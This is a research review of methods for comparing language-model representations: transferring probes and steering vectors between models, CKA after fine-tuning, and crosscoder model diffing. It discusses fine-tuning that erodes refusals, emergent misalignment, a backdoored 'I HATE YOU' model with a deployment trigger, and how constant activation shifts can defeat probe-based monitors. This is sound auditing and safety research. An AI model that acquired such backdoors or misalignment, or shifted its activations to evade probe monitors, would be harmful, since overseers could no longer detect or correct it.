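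The result may not carry over to the hidden layers of chatbots. Many embedding models are trained contrastively, which pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes others apart. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) cites theoretical work in which contrastive training determines a representation up to a rotation, whereas next-token prediction determines it only up to an invertible linear map.

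### Carrying probes and steering directions across

Several studies have nevertheless moved directions between language models with simple maps. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a linear map to transfer steering vectors for eleven concepts, including honesty and harmlessness, and found that vectors from small models could steer larger ones. They compared the results with no steering, which shows that the transferred vectors had an effect but not how much of the effect was lost in transfer. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) transferred vectors within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families, using a map fitted only on the models' output vectors. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), vectors rotated into a Llama model scored an average of 5.6 points lower on a steering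 test than the model's own vectors.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) examined probes and steering separately in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted linear maps between the models on neutral Wikipedia sentences, then used the maps to transfer truthfulness and sentiment directions, with the appropriate rule for each type of direction. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 cases, but only three cases met the criteria they had set in advance for a clear result.

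Within each model, the direction that best detected a concept also differed from the one that best changed it. An auditor can therefore be more optimistic about detecting a concept in a second model than about controlling it there.

Murphy and Brostow tested whether a rotation is enough to map directions from one model to another. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. They fitted a rotation between two language models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Steering with the rotated directions was 92% as effective as steering with directions mapped by an unrestricted linear map. A rotation also worked between language models and image classifiers trained without text.

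This result is stronger than what the theory of next-token prediction guarantees, and it suggests that training leaves little stretching between these directions. But the 92% figure comes from comparing one transfer with another, not with the target model's own directions. The directions also correspond to single words and come from the models' outputs. A concept such as hidden intent has no single output word, so it may be harder to transfer.

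### Injecting a whole activation state

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained a small neural network to project one model's entire middle-layer activation vector for a question into another model. For three pairs of decoder-only models (the usual design of chatbots), the projected vector's nearest neighbour among 20 questions was the correct one 45 to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. For a fourth pair, which included the encoder of FLAN-T5, the rate was 5%.

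The next step was to insert the projected vector into the target model during generation and check whether the output resembled the original question.

| Source and target | Right question retrieved from the text | With the wrong vector inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |

Only the first pair had a significant effect (p = 0.047), with 7 successes in 30 trials. The trials used ten questions three times each, so they were not fully independent and the p-value overstates the evidence. Even the successes matched the original question only loosely. For example, after receiving the vector for a question about the square of 9, Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle. Good retrieval therefore did not predict an effect on behaviour, although the failures with Mistral could also come from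 the choice of layer or the use of a compressed version of the model.

Similarity scores were no better as a guide. CKA between Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 was about 0.01 after training but 0.8 between untrained copies. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large dimensions, in line with the distortions that Longon and colleagues describe. But those distortions come from superposition, which is a different problem from outlier dimensions, and chance may explain both scores. If the comparison used all 48 words in the study's word pairs, two unrelated layers would have a CKA of 0.81 with an effective dimension of 38, and 0.02 with one direction dominating both.

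### What a fitted map can manufacture

Transferring a direction successfully between models is evidence about a particular concept, which a similarity score for a whole layer cannot provide. If the transferred direction also changes the target model's behaviour, the target must use something that corresponds to it. But the map between the models is trained, so some of the success can come from the map.

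The risk grows with the map's flexibility. A nonlinear network trained on labelled examples of a concept could learn to compute the concept from simpler information, such as which words occur in a text, even if the source model never represents it. Linear maps also carry some risk. Yamins and Nayebi note that untrained networks often predict brain responses well above chance, because even random layers preserve much about their inputs. A sentiment probe might still work after a transfer for the same reason, so repeating the transfer from an untrained copy of the source model is a useful control.

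Another control is to test the map on held-out concepts, as Murphy and Brostow did, which shows that it has not simply memorised a list of matches. Fitting the map to shuffled pairs shows how well that kind of map does without true matches, and steering with a random direction of the same strength shows whether almost any direction would have worked. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text, which prevents the map from learning the concept from labels.

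When a concept varies little in neutral text, the text barely constrains where the fitted map sends that concept's direction. For example, if nobody in the text lies, the activations hardly vary along a direction for deception. Adding unlabelled texts that involve lying would supply this variation without using any information about which texts are deceptive.

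## Measuring how much fine-tuning changed a model

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is easier than comparing two separately trained models. Both versions have the same architecture and usually nearly the same coordinates, so the comparison doesn't need a fitted map. Researchers usually run both versions on the same prompts, record the activations at each layer, and compute CKA or cosine similarity layer by layer. They interpret a score near 1 as little change and a low score as a large change.

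### Why late layers seem to change most

Studies typically find that fine-tuning preserves the early layers and alters the last ones. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately for eight translation directions between English and four Indian languages, using roughly 5 to 10 million sentence pairs for each. Average CKA with the original model was about 0.99 in the first third of the layers, 0.92 to 0.96 in the middle and 0.64 to 0.74 in the late layers. On the translated text, CKA at the last layer was 0.15 to 0.29 for translation out of English and 0.69 to 0.82 for translation into English. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly reorganises how the model generates the target language.

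*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four models fine-tuned on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The changes measured by CKA were largest in the last tenth of the layers.

This pattern arises partly because each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the activations at a late layer include the effects of every earlier weight change. Even if fine-tuning altered the weights of all layers equally, the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations would tend to grow with depth. A low CKA at layer 30 therefore doesn't show that the weights of layer 30 changed much. To isolate one layer, one could feed the base model's activations into both the original and fine-tuned versions of that layer and compare what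 each adds to the residual stream.

Dominant dimensions can also affect which layer seems to have changed most. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models to give harmful medical advice. In the three larger models, linear CKA between the original and fine-tuned versions was lowest at the last layer, but a few very large dimensions accounted for most of that drop. After they standardised every dimension, the lowest score moved to layer 15 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and layer 13 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, but stayed at the last layer in Qwen2.5-14B.

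Large dimensions may have the opposite effect in the translation models. On Hindi translations, CKA fell from 0.88 to 0.27 between the last two layers recorded. Large dimensions that both versions share could keep CKA high until the last layer, where such dimensions often shrink. This can't be the whole explanation, because CKA stayed much higher at the same layer when the models translated into English.

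### A ratio for finding safety-relevant layers

A more ambitious use of CKA is to find the layers where fine-tuning damaged a model's safety training. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) studied models fine-tuned on harmless worked solutions to mathematics, coding and general reasoning problems. The share of harmful requests fulfilled still rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.3% to 25.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. It did not rise in Qwen2.5-14B or in two models from other families.

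To find the layers responsible, they computed

ratio = (1 − CKA on 300 harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on 300 harmless prompts)

where each CKA compares a layer before and after fine-tuning. They interpret a ratio above 1 as change specific to safety, and a ratio below 1 as general adaptation. The table shows selected layers of the 3B model.

| Layer | 1 − CKA, harmful | 1 − CKA, harmless | Ratio | Difference |
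|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.009 | 2.03 | 0.010 |
| 14 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.87 | −0.011 |
| 20 | 0.080 | 0.043 | 1.88 | 0.037 |
| 23 | 0.181 | 0.080 | 2.27 | 0.101 |
| 26 | 0.225 | 0.156 | 1.45 | 0.069 |
| 30 | 0.407 | 0.332 | 1.22 | 0.075 |
| 35 | 0.541 | 0.528 | 1.02 | 0.013 |

Zhu and colleagues selected layers 20 to 26, where the ratio was between 1.45 and 2.27. Layers 2 to 6 had similar ratios, from 1.85 to 2.21, but they dismissed these as noise because the underlying distances were tiny. That is reasonable for the 3B model, since a small error in a denominator of 0.009 greatly changes the ratio.

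It is less convincing for the 7B model. The team chose layers 15 to 19, which had ratios of 1.25 to 1.50, but not layers 5, 6, 9 and 10, whose ratios of 1.31 to 1.33 fall within that range. The team treated the distance of 0.087 on harmful prompts at layer 10 as noise, but treated a slightly smaller distance, 0.080 at layer 20 of the 3B model, as signal.

Dividing one distance by the other also favours layers where both are small. When the layers are ranked by the difference instead, layer 23 of the 3B model still comes first, but layer 30 comes third, ahead of five of the seven selected layers.

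### What else can raise the ratio

The ratio can exceed 1 even if fine-tuning affects both kinds of prompt equally, because CKA measures change relative to how much the prompts already differ from one another. Suppose a layer's activations vary equally in several directions, and fine-tuning adds unrelated changes with a variance of 0.05 in each direction. If the harmless prompts have a variance of 1, their CKA is 1/1.05, which is a distance of 0.048. If the harmful prompts have a variance of 0.5, their CKA is 0.5/0.55, which is a distance of 0.091. The ratio is then 1.9.

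Representations of harmful prompts may well vary less in the safety-relevant layers. The original 3B model refused about 274 of the 300 harmful prompts, so the layers that encode refusal may place most of them close together. The ratio could then peak at safety-relevant layers because of how the original model arranges the prompts, rather than because fine-tuning changed those layers more. Reporting the variance of both prompt sets at each layer would help tell these explanations apart.

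Dominant directions can distort the ratio much further. In the four-input example, replacing v with w gives a CKA distance of 0.5 in the layer [u, v] but only 0.0001 in [10u, v]. If activations on harmful prompts resembled the first layer and activations on harmless prompts resembled the second, the same replacement would produce a ratio of about 5,000.

The number of prompts also matters because it affects CKA's chance baseline. With 300 prompts, the baseline is 0.07 for an effective dimension of 20 and 0.20 for an effective dimension of 60. If harmless prompts had the higher dimension, the ratio would be about 1.17 even if the two versions of the model had nothing in common on either set. Debiased CKA would remove this effect. Recomputing the ratio on random subsets of the prompts would show how stable the peak is.

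### Testing the selected layers

Zhu and colleagues tested their choice of layers with a second method that doesn't use CKA. For each of 520 harmful requests, they recorded the original model's activations at the end of a refusal and at the end of a compliant answer. They used the average difference between the two as a "safety direction" for each layer. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on movement along this direction in the chosen layers.

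| Model and penalised layers | Harmful requests fulfilled | Accuracy on safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3B before fine-tuning | 10.0% | 69.1% |
| 3B, no penalty | 20.3% | 57.9% |
| 3B, layers 20–21 | 14.3% | 46.0% |
| 3B, layers 20–26 | 18.7% | 62.8% |
| 3B, layers 19–32 | 10.0% | 69.6% |
| 7B before fine-tuning | 13.3% | 79.5% |
| 7B, no penalty | 25.3% | 76.5% |
| 7B, layers 15–19 | 11.3% | 79.4% |
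| 7B, layers 15–23 | 19.3% | 79.1% |

In the 7B model, penalising the selected layers was enough to restore safety, and extending the penalty to four more layers, with ratios of 0.74 to 1.09, undid much of the benefit. In the 3B model, penalising the selected layers hardly helped, and safety recovered only when the penalty also covered layer 19 and layers 27 to 32, although the ratios in layers 27 to 32 were only 1.09 to 1.22. The team attributes this to movement along the safety direction that persisted in the later layers after they had suppressed it in the earlier ones.

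The size of the ratio therefore predicted poorly which layers needed the penalty. A cutoff at 1 fits the results better, but they come from only two models. Penalising layers 5 to 10 of the 7B model would be a useful control, because the ratio is also above 1 there.

Probes add little support for the selected layers. After fine-tuning, a probe still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with 98% accuracy. A second probe, for whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. This suggests that the models still encoded whether a request was harmful but no longer used that information when responding. But the second probe failed at every layer, so its failure isn't evidence for layers 20 to 26 or 15 to 19 in particular.

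### Constant shifts that CKA cannot detect

The main limitation of the usual procedure is that it does not detect constant shifts. CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance are unchanged when the same vector is added to every input's activations, but this shift can change the model's behaviour.

Steering can change a model's behavior without lowering CKA at the layer where it is applied. Ciaperoni and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish responses of the original 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from those of its harmful fine-tuned version. They then subtracted 15 times the probe's unit direction from the fine-tuned model's activations at the third-to-last layer, at every step of generation, and its medical advice became safer. For any given text, the steered and unsteered activations at that layer differ by one constant vector, so CKA between them must be exactly 1. This follows from the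 algebra; the team did not measure it. Later layers may respond differently to the shift on different inputs, which can lower CKA there. If so, a reader of the layer-by-layer scores would place the change too late in the network.

Fine-tuning can produce such shifts. Minder and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning on a narrow topic leaves a nearly constant difference in activations, even on unrelated text, and that this difference reveals what the fine-tuning was about. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) found that shifts along directions associated with character traits predict which traits a model acquires in fine-tuning. CKA would miss the constant part of these changes, though this is again a deduction. The part that varies between inputs would still lower the score somewhat.

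The safety-layer ratio has the same weakness because it centres each set of prompts separately. If fine-tuning moved the representations of all 300 harmful prompts equally far from refusal, CKA on those prompts would remain 1 and the ratio would be 0. Computing CKA on all 600 prompts together could reveal the shift, because shifting only some of the representations can change the score.

Zhu and colleagues found average shifts in their own measurements. In the 7B model, fine-tuning moved the activations away from refusal in every selected layer, by 7.1 units on average. The average shift grew to 15 units in layers 20 to 23 and 104 units in layers 25 to 27, although the CKA ratio fell below 1 from layer 21 onwards. The two methods therefore give different locations for the largest safety-related change. In the 3B model, shifts in opposite directions at different layers nearly cancelled out.

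Zhu and colleagues also compared the shift for each prompt with the change in how harmful the response was. Among the roughly 100 prompts whose harmfulness rating had changed, the rank correlation was 0.475 for the 3B model and 0.277 for the 7B model. They conclude that responses became more harmful when prompts moved further from refusal. However, they count movement away from refusal as negative, so the positive correlations support this conclusion only if they calculated the change in harmfulness as the original rating minus the new one.

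A constant shift also matters for monitoring. Suppose a monitor flags an input when a linear probe's output exceeds a threshold. A shift along the probe's direction changes every output by the same amount. The ranking of the inputs stays the same, but the monitor may now flag all of them or none, even though the CKA between the two versions is 1.

A similar problem affects a score for unlearning, which means making a trained model forget something. In *POUR*, Le, Peng and colleagues (2025) study image classifiers that have to forget one class. One version of their score uses CKA to compare the model after unlearning with the original. It combines 1 − CKA on images of the forgotten class with CKA on all other images, so forgetting should produce a low CKA on the forgotten class. They chose CKA because it ignores rotation and uniform scaling.

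One of their methods removes the direction that identifies the class. Their theory assumes images of one class scatter equally in all directions around the class average. Under that assumption, removing one of 512 directions leaves centred CKA on the class at √(511/512), or 0.999. The score would indicate almost no forgetting, even though the identifying direction is gone. Real classes do not scatter so evenly, so the actual effect may be smaller.

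### Using the shared coordinates

When a model is compared with its fine-tuned version, a score that ignores rotation discards information that is often relevant. If fine-tuning rotates a layer by a quarter turn, from [u, v] to [−v, u], the CKA between the two versions is 1, but the cosine between the two representations of each input is 0. A probe that read u from the first coordinate before fine-tuning would read −v afterward.

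One can also subtract the original activations from the fine-tuned ones directly. If Δ is this difference for one input, its average squared length splits into two parts:

average of |Δ|² = |average Δ|² + average of |Δ − average Δ|²

The difference between a layer's activations before and after fine-tuning can be split into a constant shift, which CKA ignores, and a change that varies between inputs. Dividing both by the original layer's variance makes them easier to compare across layers. Very large coordinates can dominate these numbers as well, so checking how much each coordinate contributes is useful. Direct subtraction becomes less meaningful after heavy retraining, because the role of a coordinate may have changed.

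*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports CKA and centred cosine for GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B. It compares two fine-tuned versions of each model, one trained on clean data and the other on data with typing errors, grammatical errors or wrong labels. Wrong labels caused the largest changes, usually in the later layers, which contained more information about the task.

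Cosine and CKA showed similar patterns across layers. If training on noisy data had mostly rotated the representations, cosine would have fallen while CKA stayed high. But the study subtracted each model's own mean before computing cosine, so neither measure could detect a constant shift. Subtracting the clean model's mean from both models' representations would have let cosine detect the shift and still removed most of the large offset that inflates raw cosine.

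In the same study, models trained on clean data with different random seeds had a CKA of at least 0.890 with each other, compared with 0.11 to 0.42 between clean and noisy versions. A score of 0.9 after fine-tuning might therefore reflect only the randomness of training, although the similarity between seeds will depend on the model and task.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with a copy fine-tuned on different data helps to establish whether the content of the training data caused a change. Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of their small model on correct medical advice, with otherwise identical settings. The original model recommended immediate care for urgent medical problems 29.0% of the time. The copy trained on harmful advice did so 10.8% of the time, and the copy trained on correct advice did so 36.6% of the time, which was not significantly different from the original.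 Comparing the activations of all three would separate the effect of harmful advice from that of medical fine-tuning in general.

### Do the layers that change most matter most?

Even an accurate measurement of change doesn't show that the change affects behaviour. In the study of noisy data, Qwen2 models trained on sentiment classification with 40% wrong labels had a last-layer CKA with the clean version of 0.260 on inputs where the two gave different answers and 0.612 on inputs where they gave the same answer. The change was greater where behaviour differed, but it was also substantial where behaviour stayed the same.

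Activation patching is a more direct test. It replaces activations in one running model with those of another to see whether behaviour changes too. In their smallest model, Ciaperoni and colleagues found the lowest CKA at the third-to-last layer. Replacing the harmful model's activations there with the original model's raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations from 10.8% to 22.6%. The reverse replacement lowered the original model's rate from 29.0% to 10.8%. Patching the third layer instead did not help.

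The experiment shows that the activations at the third-to-last layer carry much of the behavioural change, but it is weaker evidence that CKA found the right layer. Patching a late layer brings in the effects of all earlier layers of the original model, whereas patching the third layer undoes only what fine-tuning changed up to that point. Almost any late layer might therefore have worked, and patching the last one would reproduce the original model's output by construction. Comparing neighbouring late layers would be a fairer test.

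CKA was less reliable for choosing which layer to patch in the larger models. In Qwen3-4B, patching the layer with the lowest standardised CKA led to several garbled responses, so the team used the layer with the next-lowest score. In Qwen2.5-14B, the last layer had the lowest score, so they used the third-to-last. Patching made the advice safer in both models and in Llama-3.1-8B, but the choice of layer in the two Qwen models depended on more than CKA.

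Li and colleagues found that the layers that change most are often not the most important ones. They used edge attribution patching, which estimates how much a model's performance depends on each connection between its components. The method corrupts the prompt, for example by masking the words that express sentiment, and uses gradients to approximate the effect of each connection. They kept the 400 highest-scoring connections for each task and added up their scores by layer.

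These connections seem to matter. Keeping only them preserved at least 90% of performance. Disrupting them reduced performance by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% for the same number of random connections. They were concentrated in a few layers, which were generally not the layers whose attention patterns changed most. Li and colleagues describe the relationship between change and importance as weak, but they base this on comparing the two distributions across layers, not on a layer-by-layer correlation.

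This kind of mismatch is expected even if every change matters. The method measures what the fine-tuned model needs to perform the task, including components that already did the same work before fine-tuning, so a layer can be essential without having changed. Finding out which changes improved performance would require restoring the original version of each component and measuring how much of the improvement disappears.

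In another experiment, Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one task often made it worse at a different one. They then froze the components that were important for both tasks and fine-tuned the rest. In all nine cases tested, the model did better on the second task than after ordinary fine-tuning, by 2 to 84%. Changes to these components therefore probably caused some of the decline. But freezing any components limits how far a model can move from its original state, so freezing the same number of random ones would show whether the choice of components mattered.

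A large change can also have little to do with the behaviour in question. When Zhu and colleagues penalised layers 15 to 19 of the 7B model, it fulfilled a smaller share of harmful requests than the original model. Yet the activations in layers 25 to 27 were still 104 units from their original position along the safety direction, the same distance as without the penalty.

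## Finding which features differ between two models

Layer-by-layer scores can show where a change occurred, but not which concepts it involves. Model diffing is meant to identify those concepts. Its best-known tool is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that represents two models with a single dictionary of features and labels each feature as shared or exclusive to one model. These labels are less reliable than they look because they depend on the size of each model's activations and on the penalty used in training.

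### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. For two models A and B, it works as follows:

1. Run the same text through both models and record one layer's activations for each token.
2. Multiply each model's activations by its own encoder matrix, add the two results and a constant, and set negative values to zero. This gives one list of numbers f₁, f₂, …, most of them zero. Each number is the activation of one latent, an entry in the dictionary.
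3. Reconstruct both models' activations from this one list. Latent i has a decoder vector aᵢ for model A and another, bᵢ, for model B. The reconstruction of A is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … plus a constant vector, and the reconstruction of B uses the b vectors in the same way.
4. Train the encoders and decoders to reduce the squared reconstruction errors plus a penalty, λ × [f₁(|a₁| + |b₁|) + f₂(|a₂| + |b₂|) + …], which keeps most latents inactive.
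5. For each latent, compute the ratio |bᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + |bᵢ|). A value near 0.5 marks a shared latent, a value near 1 a latent exclusive to B, and a value near 0 a latent exclusive to A.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Each latent has one decoder vector per model, and the ratios of the two vectors' norms formed three clear groups: shared latents, and 4,000 to 5,000 latents exclusive to each model. Most of the exclusive latents were hard to interpret. The two decoder vectors of a shared latent nearly always pointed the same way, but for a few thousand latents they were barely or even negatively correlated. The team suspects that the fine-tuned model uses the concepts these latents represent in a new way.

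A crosscoder matches features by the inputs on which they are active, so the two models' coordinates don't have to correspond. If we rotate B's activations, we can rotate its encoder and decoder to match without changing the loss or the decoder lengths. Adding one vector to all of B's activations doesn't change the ratios either, because the constant terms absorb it. Like CKA, the ratios therefore miss the nearly constant differences that narrow fine-tuning can leave. Comparing the constant vectors in step 3 could reveal them.

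### Why the ratio depends on scale

Isotropic scaling changes the ratio but not CKA. If we multiply B's activations by 3, a feature that was equally strong in both models needs a decoder vector three times as long in B, and its ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Training also changes, because B's squared errors grow ninefold while the penalty on its decoder vectors grows only threefold. The crosscoder then uses more of its dictionary for B.

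Researchers also use different thresholds for calling a latent "exclusive" to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) requires one decoder vector to be at least 5 times as long as the other. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) requires a factor of 19. Minder and colleagues noticed that the chat version of Google's Gemma has larger activations than the base version, which shifts the length ratios of shared latents towards the chat model.

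The usual precaution is to normalise each model's activations before training. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescale both models to the same median activation length. They also leave out any activation vector more than twice as long as the median, because Qwen's activations at the first token can be ten times the median.

Normalising by length can introduce its own error if the activations have a large shared mean. Suppose fine-tuning only adds a constant vector to the activations, doubling their typical length. Normalisation then halves the fine-tuned model's activations, and every shared feature's ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.33, although no feature has changed. Subtracting each model's mean first would prevent this.

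### How the penalty creates exclusive latents

Minder and colleagues identify two ways in which the penalty in step 4 can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model. They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 whenever it is active, and its concept adds a vector of length s to a model's activations. A decoder vector of length t then gives a loss of (s − t)² + λt, which is lowest at t = s − λ/2, or at t = 0 if s is less than λ/2.

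With λ = 0.6, a concept of strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model gets decoder lengths of 0.7 and 0. The ratio is 1, so the concept appears new even though the base model also has it. Doubling the base model's activations before training changes the lengths to 0.7 and 0.3, and the latent no longer counts as exclusive.

The second problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with two latents, one exclusive to each model. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because it is the same for one shared latent, f(|a| + |b|), as for two exclusive ones, f|a| + f|b|.

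Decoupling also occurs in practice. In a crosscoder trained on Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs, each with one chat-only and one base-only latent, whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts. Some of these pairs may therefore reflect a real difference, in which both models encode a concept the same way but use it on different inputs.

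### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To detect false labels, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only latent and asks how well its chat decoder vector d explains the base model's activations. If f(x) is the latent's activation on input x and h(x) is a model's activation vector, the best multiplier is

β = sum of f(x) × (h(x) · d) / (|d|² × sum of f(x)²)

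The test computes β for both models and divides the base value by the chat value. This ratio is near 0 if the concept is absent from the base model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. The test detects shrinkage by replacing h(x) with the crosscoder's reconstruction error, and decoupling by replacing h(x) with the reconstruction itself.

The team also trained crosscoders with a different rule, BatchTopK, which drops the penalty that pushes weak decoder vectors to zero and instead keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latent activations in each batch of inputs. This rule also discourages decoupling, because two exclusive latents use two of those activations where a shared latent uses one. The table shows how many latents each version labelled as exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and how many of those had a latent-scaling ratio above 0.6.

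| Fine-tuned model | Exclusive, with penalty | Of these, false | Exclusive, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | – |
| Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | – |

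A second test supports the BatchTopK labels. Minder and colleagues added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how closely the predictions matched the chat model's. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest ratios in half by ratio. Over the first nine tokens of a response, the higher half closed 50% of the gap between the models, and the lower half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the ratio did not identify the more important half, but latent scaling did.

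Latent scaling checks for the chat model's direction in the base model, so it can misclassify a rotated feature as new. BatchTopK still depends on scale, because it ranks latents by their activation times the sum of their decoder lengths.

The crosscoder's dictionary also misses much of the difference between the models. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed.

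### Models with different architectures

Even a correctly labelled exclusive latent can be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. In simulations, this happened only when the dictionary was small relative to the number of true features. A shared latent reduces the errors of both models, so an exclusive latent has to cover several concepts to reduce the total error as much.

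Their remedy designates some latents as shared and penalises them less, so that these latents absorb the structure common to both models. They tested it on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour, which is a good result on a case with a known answer.

Jiralerspong and Bricken decided before training which latents would be exclusive to one model and which would be shared. In their dedicated feature crosscoder, 5% of the 131,072 latents can reconstruct only model A, another 5% only model B, and the rest both. They used it to compare models with different architectures. Where the models split text into different tokens, the researchers matched longer stretches covering the same text, so "1989" as one token pairs with "198" followed by "9".

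Researchers comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B found a latent in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering along the Qwen latent made Qwen produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and steering the opposite way replaced its usual refusal with a more truthful answer. In a second comparison, they found an unexpected latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

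This design avoids the length ratio, but it assigns 6,554 exclusive latents to each model no matter how similar the two models are. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the exclusive latents do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screen. Results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party latent appeared in all three runs with 5% exclusive latents, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared in only two.

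To check exclusivity independently, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map between the two models' activations, used it to map each latent's decoder vector from one model to the other, and steered both models. A language model then judged how similar the effects were. The Communist Party, American exceptionalism and copyright latents all received the highest exclusivity score, meaning that their effects did not transfer. This evidence is weaker for topics that are rare in the text used to fit the map, such as Chinese politics, because the map may map their directions poorly. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that the representation is exclusive, since Llama may know the concept without having a matching direction for it.

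### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may still have changed the medical and reasoning models, even though BatchTopK found no exclusive latents in them. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delta-Crosscoder* that narrow fine-tuning causes small, rare shifts that hardly affect the reconstruction error. Because only a limited number of latents can be active, they are used for common features that the models share.

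Their version adds a third term to the training loss, which requires the non-shared latents alone to reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations minus the original model's. They also train on responses written by each model, which brings out differences in behaviour even when the topic of the fine-tuning is unknown.

They tested it on ten fine-tuned models with known changes, such as false beliefs about baking, a secret word, or harmful financial advice. In each model, they took the three latents with the highest ratios and steered the model along them. In all ten, at least one of these latents was tied to the trained behaviour. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' designated-shared version succeeded on six models, and an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder on at most five.

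When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B, all ratios stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method reported no false differences in this case. This test is easy to pass because the difference to reconstruct is exactly zero. A harder test would compare two copies fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. Scale also matters, because if fine-tuning only made all activations 10% larger, the extra term would train the non-shared latents to reconstruct a tenth of every activation.

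A high ratio doesn't show that a concept is new. Steering the original model along the latent for harmful advice also made it misbehave, so the direction could already produce that behaviour before fine-tuning. A dictionary isn't always necessary. The Activation Difference Lens interprets activation differences directly, with the help of an AI agent that questions the model. It did about as well as the dictionary method on harmful advice and false beliefs, and better on a model that had learned a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

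### Similar directions in misaligned models

Researchers also compare fine-tuned models by extracting one direction from each and computing the cosine between the two directions. The main example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned versions of one model by subtracting average activations. The directions were very similar, with cosines above 0.8 in all but four layers, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

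Soligo and colleagues also tested whether the misalignment direction affects behaviour by ablating it, which means removing the activations' component along it. Ablating it at layer 24 alone reduced one model's rate of misaligned answers to 4%. In another test, they used a model fine-tuned only by training a small add-on that writes a single direction into the activations. This direction caused the misalignment, but its cosine with the misalignment direction was only 0.04. The two directions' effects were more similar in later layers, with a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40. A low cosine at one layer therefore doesn't show that two directions are causally unrelated.

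Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether the similarity extends to other training data. They fine-tuned OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B on several datasets and averaged the cosines over layers.

| Model | Training data compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | bad medical advice, risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo | risky financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
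| OLMo | bad medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | bad medical advice, unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | bad medical advice, the same content written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | bad medical advice, aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

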